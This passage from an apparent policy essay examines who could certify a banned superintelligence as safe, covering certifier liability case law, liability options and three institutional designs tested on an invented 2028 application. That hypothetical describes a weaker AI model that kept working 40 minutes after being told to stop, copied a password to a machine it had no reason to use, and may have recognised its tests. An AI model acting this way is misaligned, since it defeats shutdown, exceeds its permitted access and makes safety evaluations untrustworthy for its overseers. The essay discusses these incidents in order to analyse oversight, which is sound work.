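| A person injured by a system that the Report had certified | The government or the writers | Negligence | Uncertain, but much better than the investor's |
| A company whose system the Report called unsafe | The chair, the writers or the publisher | Defamation | Low if the finding was careful, because English law has a public interest defence |
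| A company that the Report refused to certify | The certifying body | Judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully | Reasonable if the body broke its own rules, but the usual remedy is a new decision |

The injured person would probably prefer to sue the government, which has more money than the Report's writers. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people claim for harm done by the government's employees and agents. But the British government has always insisted that the writers are independent. Their independence makes the Report credible, but it could also let the government argue that they are neither employees nor agents, and that it isn't liable for their mistakes.

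Claimants could also sue writers in the writers' home countries. Bengio lives in Quebec, whose civil code imposes a general duty not to injure others through one's own fault, so a claimant there would not have to satisfy the Caparo test. He would be an obvious defendant, because the Report gives its chair "ultimate responsibility" for it. Writers in the United States would have more protection, since American courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they publish. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), the court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it to choose mushrooms to eat. Courts might not extend the same protection to a certificate.

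### How courts have treated paid certifiers

#### The sinking of the Nicholas H

In 1986 the cargo ship Nicholas H developed cracks in its hull on a voyage from South America to Europe and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, an organisation that shipowners pay to inspect their vessels, called for permanent repairs, but after the owners objected to the cost, he agreed that the ship could sail after temporary repairs. The welding failed within about a day and the ship sank a week later. The cargo was worth about $6 million, but the law capped what the shipowners had to pay at about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the classification society for the rest.

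The House of Lords ruled for the society in 1995 by four to one. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the surveyor had been careless, but held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to make the society pay. International rules already divided the risks between shipowners and cargo owners, and a claim against the society would upset that division. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, added that classification societies work for the safety of everyone at sea, and that the threat of lawsuits might make them more defensive and divert their staff from inspections.

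A nonprofit AI certifier could make the same argument, but the ruling concerned lost cargo, and the judges in Perrett declined to extend it to an injured passenger's claim. Protecting a certifier for the sake of public safety would also be odd when members of the public had been hurt.

#### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Staff knew about inspections in advance and hid the evidence. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the company's implants. PIP went bankrupt, so women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that PIP had paid to approve its quality system.

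One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany, whose highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice to interpret the law on medical devices. The European court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test implants or check a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Their work was meant to protect patients, but each country's law determined whether patients could claim damages. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason for suspicion. In 2020 it accepted in another case that such certifiers can in principle owe patients compensation.

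French courts eventually reached a different result. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021. The argument was largely about PIP's purchases of the approved gel, which were far too small for the number of implants it sold. The certifier could have noticed this by checking the purchase records.

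An AI examiner could make a similar check by comparing a company's spending on computing power with the training runs it had declared. The certifier's legal position would be harder to manage. TÜV Rheinland won in one country and lost in another in cases about the same manufacturer under the same European rules. A worldwide certifier without immunity could face conflicting rulings like these in almost 200 countries.

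#### An American vaccine

Governments can sometimes be sued over their own approvals. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving required safety data. American law protects the government from suits over officials' policy judgments, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that this protection does not apply when an agency skips a mandatory step. A similar rule would be useful for a certifier because it would let examiners make difficult judgments without fear of liability, while still allowing suits over skipped checks.

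### Options for a certifying body

A law or treaty that creates a certifier can settle these questions in advance.

| Option | Who pays the victims | Effect on recruitment | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nobody has to | Makes it easiest | Members can speak freely, but carelessness costs them little |
| Only the institution is liable | The certifier or its insurer | Makes it easy | The certifier's lawyers may press for vague wording |
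| Governments indemnify the members | Taxpayers | Makes it fairly easy if members trust the promise | Members may hesitate to offend the government that is protecting them |
| Compensation fund | Developers, through a levy | Makes it easier if payment replaces lawsuits | Members can admit mistakes without ruining anyone |
| Professional sanctions | Nobody | Discourages people with a reputation to lose | Encourages care, but rivals may use complaints to punish dissent |

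Full immunity may correct the excessive caution caused by fear of blame. In the earlier example, a panel member who stood to lose 10,000 units after a catastrophe approved only systems with a risk below 0.01%. Suppose 9,000 of those units came from legal liability and the rest from damage to her reputation. Immunity would raise her limit to 0.1%, the same as the public's. But if legal liability made up 9,900 units, immunity would raise her limit to 1%, which is far too high.

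Immunity also needs an exception for bribery and other bad faith. British law includes one in the immunity of the Financial Conduct Authority, which licenses financial firms. The authority does not have to pay damages unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. UN immunity has no such exception, so victims of a corrupt panel member would depend on the Secretary-General to waive the member's immunity.

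**Making only the institution liable** gives the certifier a reason to train and supervise its examiners without putting the examiners' own homes and savings at risk. However, no insurer would fully cover a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, and a certifier funded by governments would have few assets of its own.

**An indemnity** leaves members open to lawsuits, but a government promises to pay the costs. Britain already promises this to members of many public boards if they act honestly, in good faith and without recklessness. An indemnity would be the quickest way to protect the Report's writers because it needs no treaty. But it covers only money, so it would not have protected the L'Aquila scientists from prison, which they feared most.

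A compensation fund pays victims without requiring them to prove negligence. WHO helped set one up for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from COVID-19 vaccines supplied through the COVAX programme. A small levy on each dose paid for it, and people who accepted compensation gave up the right to sue.

Each AI developer could pay the expected cost of the risk it was creating into a fund. If the examiners could show only that the chance of an accident causing $1 trillion of damage was below 0.1%, the developer would pay $1 billion. Evidence that halved this bound would halve the payment, which would reward companies for investigating. The fund would be useful after accidents that leave most of the world intact, but not after the catastrophe that supporters of the ban fear most.

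**Professional sanctions** work best in licensed professions such as medicine, where a careless doctor can lose the right to practise. AI researchers don't need a licence, so a certifier could do little more than dismiss them and publish the reasons.

A combined approach could give members immunity for honest judgments but remove them for serious carelessness, hold the institution liable for skipping required steps, and pay victims from a fund. The Panel's members already have immunity, but the UN would have to accept the kind of claims it rejected in Haiti. The Report's writers have no immunity, and the Report has no legal body to hold liable. A British law could protect its writers only in British courts. The participating countries would need a treaty or matching national laws to protect Bengio in Quebec or a writer at Harvard in Massachusetts.

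## One request for certification worked through three designs

None of what follows has happened. Suppose that the United States and the other countries with leading AI developers have banned superintelligence on the terms of the Statement on Superintelligence. In March 2028 an American company asks for a finding that the superintelligence it plans to build will be safe and controllable. These facts stay the same in every version of the story:

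- The company has not built the system, so its evidence comes from an earlier, weaker model.
- The earlier model passed 3,000 staged tests without a failure.
- It also did 1,000 ordinary jobs inside the company, and two went wrong. Once it kept working for 40 minutes after an engineer told it to stop, and once it copied a password to a computer it had no reason to use. Engineers shut it down both times but cannot explain either incident.
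- The 40 members of the UN Panel study the request. Twenty-nine think the evidence is good enough and 11 do not.
- The American government wants the company to go ahead because it believes a Chinese rival is close behind.

The 3,000 clean tests would put the model's failure rate below about 0.1% if the tests resembled real use, but the two incidents make that resemblance doubtful. If the model were as likely to misbehave in a test as in an ordinary job, the chance that two incidents in 4,000 runs would both fall among the 1,000 ordinary jobs would be about 6%. Either the company was unlucky or the tests differ from ordinary work, perhaps because the model recognises them.

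The 29 blame faults in the software around the model, so they do not count the incidents as failures. The 11 count them, and two failures in 4,000 runs give an upper bound of about 0.16% on the failure rate, which is too high if the limit is 0.1%. Both groups also have to guess whether a superintelligence would behave like its weaker predecessor.

### Leaving the two bodies as they are

Neither the UN Panel nor the Report accepts applications, so the company writes a letter to each.

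The Panel could answer only that it does not enforce standards. But its members would find the question hard to ignore, so suppose they write a thematic brief. The company publishes its safety case for them to review, and nothing obliges it to mention the incidents. If it left them out, the members would see 3,000 clean tests and have much less reason for doubt. To keep the facts the same across the three designs, suppose an employee leaks the incidents to a newspaper.

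The members then split 29 to 11, and the Panel has no published rule for interpreting such a split. Tucker and colleagues criticised the Panel's preliminary report for presenting a smoothed consensus, and asked the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its way of handling minority positions. Without such rules, the co-chairs could defend either describing 29 of 40 as a broad consensus or reporting that the members disagree.

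The Report would not hold a vote, because its chair settles disputed wording. The next edition would probably say that some experts find the company's evidence convincing and others do not. Readers could not tell whether the experts had split 29 to 11 or 20 to 20.

No government could stop either publication, though the company could withhold evidence and the chairs could influence the wording. The company would then announce that most of the UN's scientists consider its system safe, and campaigners would announce, also correctly, that the scientists were divided.

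The ban would formally stay in place, because no law gives either document any effect. But if the law did not say who judges the consensus, American officials could cite the brief and declare that scientists had reached it. Officials have already made large decisions about AI at their own discretion. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a Department of Commerce directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and that officials reversed it 18 days later, without any statutory process. That directive imposed a restriction, but officials could use the same discretion to lift one.

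### Letting a political council decide

Now suppose that a treaty gives the Panel a written standard and full access to companies' files. The members report whether the company meets the standard. A council of 15 governments may lift the ban only if the members find that it does, and only with ten votes, including those of the United States and China.

Some governments might already accept parts of this. In his November 2026 speech to the Security Council, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua, but he did not propose a council with the power to lift a ban.

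This time the examiners find the incidents in the company's logs, so nobody has to leak them. When the examiners ask for an explanation, the company has none.

Whether 29 votes are enough depends on a threshold chosen years earlier. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed supermajority voting for the Panel before it existed, in line with the General Assembly's two-thirds rule. The request would pass under that rule, which requires 27 votes, but would fail if the treaty required three-quarters, or 30 votes.

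The wording on the ballot could matter as much as the threshold. A member who believes that the system will probably be safe, but that the company has not shown it, would vote yes if asked for her opinion and no if asked whether the company had proved its case. Since the ban puts the burden of proof on the developer, the ballot question should be about proof, and some of the 29 might then change their votes.

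Suppose the threshold is 27 and the finding is positive. The members should publish it before any government sees a draft, because council members who could edit it might cut the 11 dissenters' point about the incidents. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that involving policymakers in drafting can dilute the findings, particularly when scientists are estimating the likelihood of future events. It mentions accusations that the climate panel has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

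The council would then consider questions that are not the scientists' job, such as the benefits, whether the public agrees, and what rivals might do. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project breaking the ban against the risk of ending the ban and building a superintelligence themselves. A council could reasonably act on fear of a secret project, but it should say so and not claim that the scientists had settled the matter.

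In this case the council would probably refuse. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to let a company from the other country go first. The ban would probably end only for a project that both countries shared. This makes a hasty approval less likely, but the council could also refuse a company with an excellent safety case for reasons unrelated to safety.

The Panel would publish its finding, the vote count and the dissenters' reasons, and the council would later publish its decision and reasons. Many people would still hear only that scientists had called the system safe, as happened after the Fukushima review. If the council approved a system that caused a disaster, ministers would say they had followed the scientists, and the scientists would say the ministers had made the decision.

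### Letting the certificate lift the ban

In the last design, the treaty has no council, and the ban stops applying to a project as soon as the Panel certifies it. The Panel would both certify and authorise projects, as the FDA does with drugs.

If the threshold is 27, the company can start work the next day. China's only options would be to persuade a court that the Panel had broken its own rules or to leave the treaty. If the threshold is 30, the 11 dissenters are just enough to block the certificate, and the company has to persuade one of them to change their vote.

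The clearest advantage is speed when something goes wrong. If the new system ignored an order to stop during training, the Panel could suspend its certificate the same day, while a council of governments might argue for weeks. However, a treaty could keep the council and still allow a quick response by letting the scientists suspend a project on their own.

The main weakness is that a certificate cannot supply the public buy-in that the Statement also requires. A drafter could add a referendum or a vote in each parliament, but the final decision would then be political again.

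The public would hear that an international panel had certified the system as safe, but few people would read the dissent on the Panel's website.

| | The bodies as they are | A council decides | The certificate lifts the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the incidents come to light | The company admits them or somebody leaks them | Examiners find them in the logs | Examiners find them in the logs |
| What a vote of 29 to 11 means | Whatever the chairs say it means | Yes if the threshold is 27, no if it is 30 | Yes if the threshold is 27, no if it is 30 |
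| Who can block approval | The company's own government, by keeping the ban | Enough panel members, the United States, China, or any six governments on the council | Enough panel members, or a court |
| What the public hears | Two conflicting summaries of one document | A finding, then a decision | "Certified safe" |
| What happens to the ban | It stays, unless officials use the brief to lift it | It probably stays | It ends if the threshold is 27 and stays if it is 30 |

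### Why the existing bodies might be suitable

Supporters of the UN Panel have praised qualities that a certifier would need, although they were not asking it to certify anything.

One advantage of the Panel is its standing. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, emphasises that all 193 UN member states established the Panel. She contrasts it with a G7 meeting where the rest of the world watched heads of state sit down with technology executives. Maria Ressa told governments that they had created a standing body with a mandate and a timeline, according to a United Nations transcript. A company could dismiss a refusal from one country's agency as protectionism, but it would find a refusal from the Panel harder to dismiss.

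However, governments gave the Panel this standing for a job other than certification. The United States voted against the appointments even though the members could only write reports, and other governments may accept the Panel because it has no power to restrict their companies.

Its wide membership is also attractive because it would give countries that cannot examine a frontier model themselves more say in a decision that affects everyone.

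But a vote gives every member equal weight in judging the two incidents, and the members' backgrounds range from core AI research to policy and ethics. Suppose that ten members specialise in AI safety and eight of them voted no. The total of 29 to 11 would not show that most of the specialists dissented. The treaty could require a separate majority among the specialists, though governments would then argue over who counted as one. Pouget and colleagues describe a related tradeoff, in which including more people wins political support but reduces speed and clarity of purpose.

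The existing bodies also have procedures, staff and some experience, while a new organisation might need years to get started. But in the invented case, the outcome depended on things neither body has, including a right to see the logs and a voting threshold. Governments would have to create these whichever body they chose, so using an existing one would save less time than it seems.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar choice about who should write AI standards. One researcher, Fort, recommends national AI safety institutes because they could work faster than the existing international committee, although people might consider them less legitimate. Robert Trager and others propose a new International AI Organisation, within the UN or outside it, that would develop standards and monitor compliance. Trager also helped write the proposal by Morse and colleagues, which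 gives the UN Panel a different job, that of assessor.

### Why a verdict might damage them

Pouget and colleagues say that an assessment should not prescribe actions, because it would then lose scientific credibility and get caught up in global politics. Ressa told governments that the Panel was accountable "to evidence rather than to politics or profit", but a company whose application the Panel had just rejected would dispute that.

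The Panel describes itself as an early-warning system, but certifying the company's system would also give it a reason not to warn about that system, because a warning would mean admitting its own mistake. If a third incident happened, the 29 members who had voted yes would have a reason to call it another software fault.

Certifiers can earn trust too. Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society held the makers to account. Doctors rely on the FDA's reviews even though the FDA also approves the drugs. But drug and aircraft regulators make many decisions that people can compare with what happened afterwards, while a certifier of superintelligence might make only one decision that matters.

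Pouget and colleagues would go further and assign even two kinds of assessment to separate organisations. They recommended a broad UN report that governments help to write, and a faster, more technical report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. They thought that having one organisation produce both might make the technical report slower, less focused and less independent. They do not discuss certificates, but their argument seems even stronger for a certifier, because governments would care more about a verdict that could stop a company than about a paragraph in a report.

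They do recommend some links between the two reports, such as shared advisers and staff. An assessor and a certifier should not have such links, because the assessor should be free to say that the certifier got it wrong.

Appointments would also come under pressure. Suppose the threshold is 30 and the company has lost by one vote. All 40 members' terms end in February 2029, less than a year after the application. A government that wanted a different answer could wait and lobby for a list of members more likely to approve. Even when the Panel had no power over companies, the bloc of developing countries wanted more involvement in nominations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

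A treaty could reduce this pressure by staggering the terms, so that nobody could replace the whole Panel at once. It could also have officials draw the examiners by lot from a larger pool after each application arrives, so that nobody knows in advance whom to lobby. But the outcome would then depend partly on the draw. If a pool of 200 scientists split in the same proportion, 145 to 55, a random 40 of them would produce at least 30 yes votes only about four times in ten. A company that could reapply at will would soon draw a favourable panel, so it should have to bring new evidence each time.

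The most serious objection is that a verdict could add authority to a decision without adding evidence, making the decision look better supported than it is. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". In the invented case, 29 scientists can sincerely vote yes even though nobody has explained the two incidents and nobody can test the system the company wants to build.

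A supporter of certification could reply that the Panel can refuse, and would have good grounds to do so here. By refusing, the Panel would tell the company to explain the incidents and show that its model cannot recognise the tests. Without a certifier, officials might make the same decision with less evidence and no published dissent.

This reply works as long as the examiners keep refusing weak applications. But companies would keep applying, and if each weak application had a 2% chance of success, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. The law could reduce this risk by barring applications until a separate body had published a standard and examiners had successfully applied it to weaker systems. The company in this story would then have received a letter in 2028 saying that nobody could yet judge its request, and there would have been no vote.
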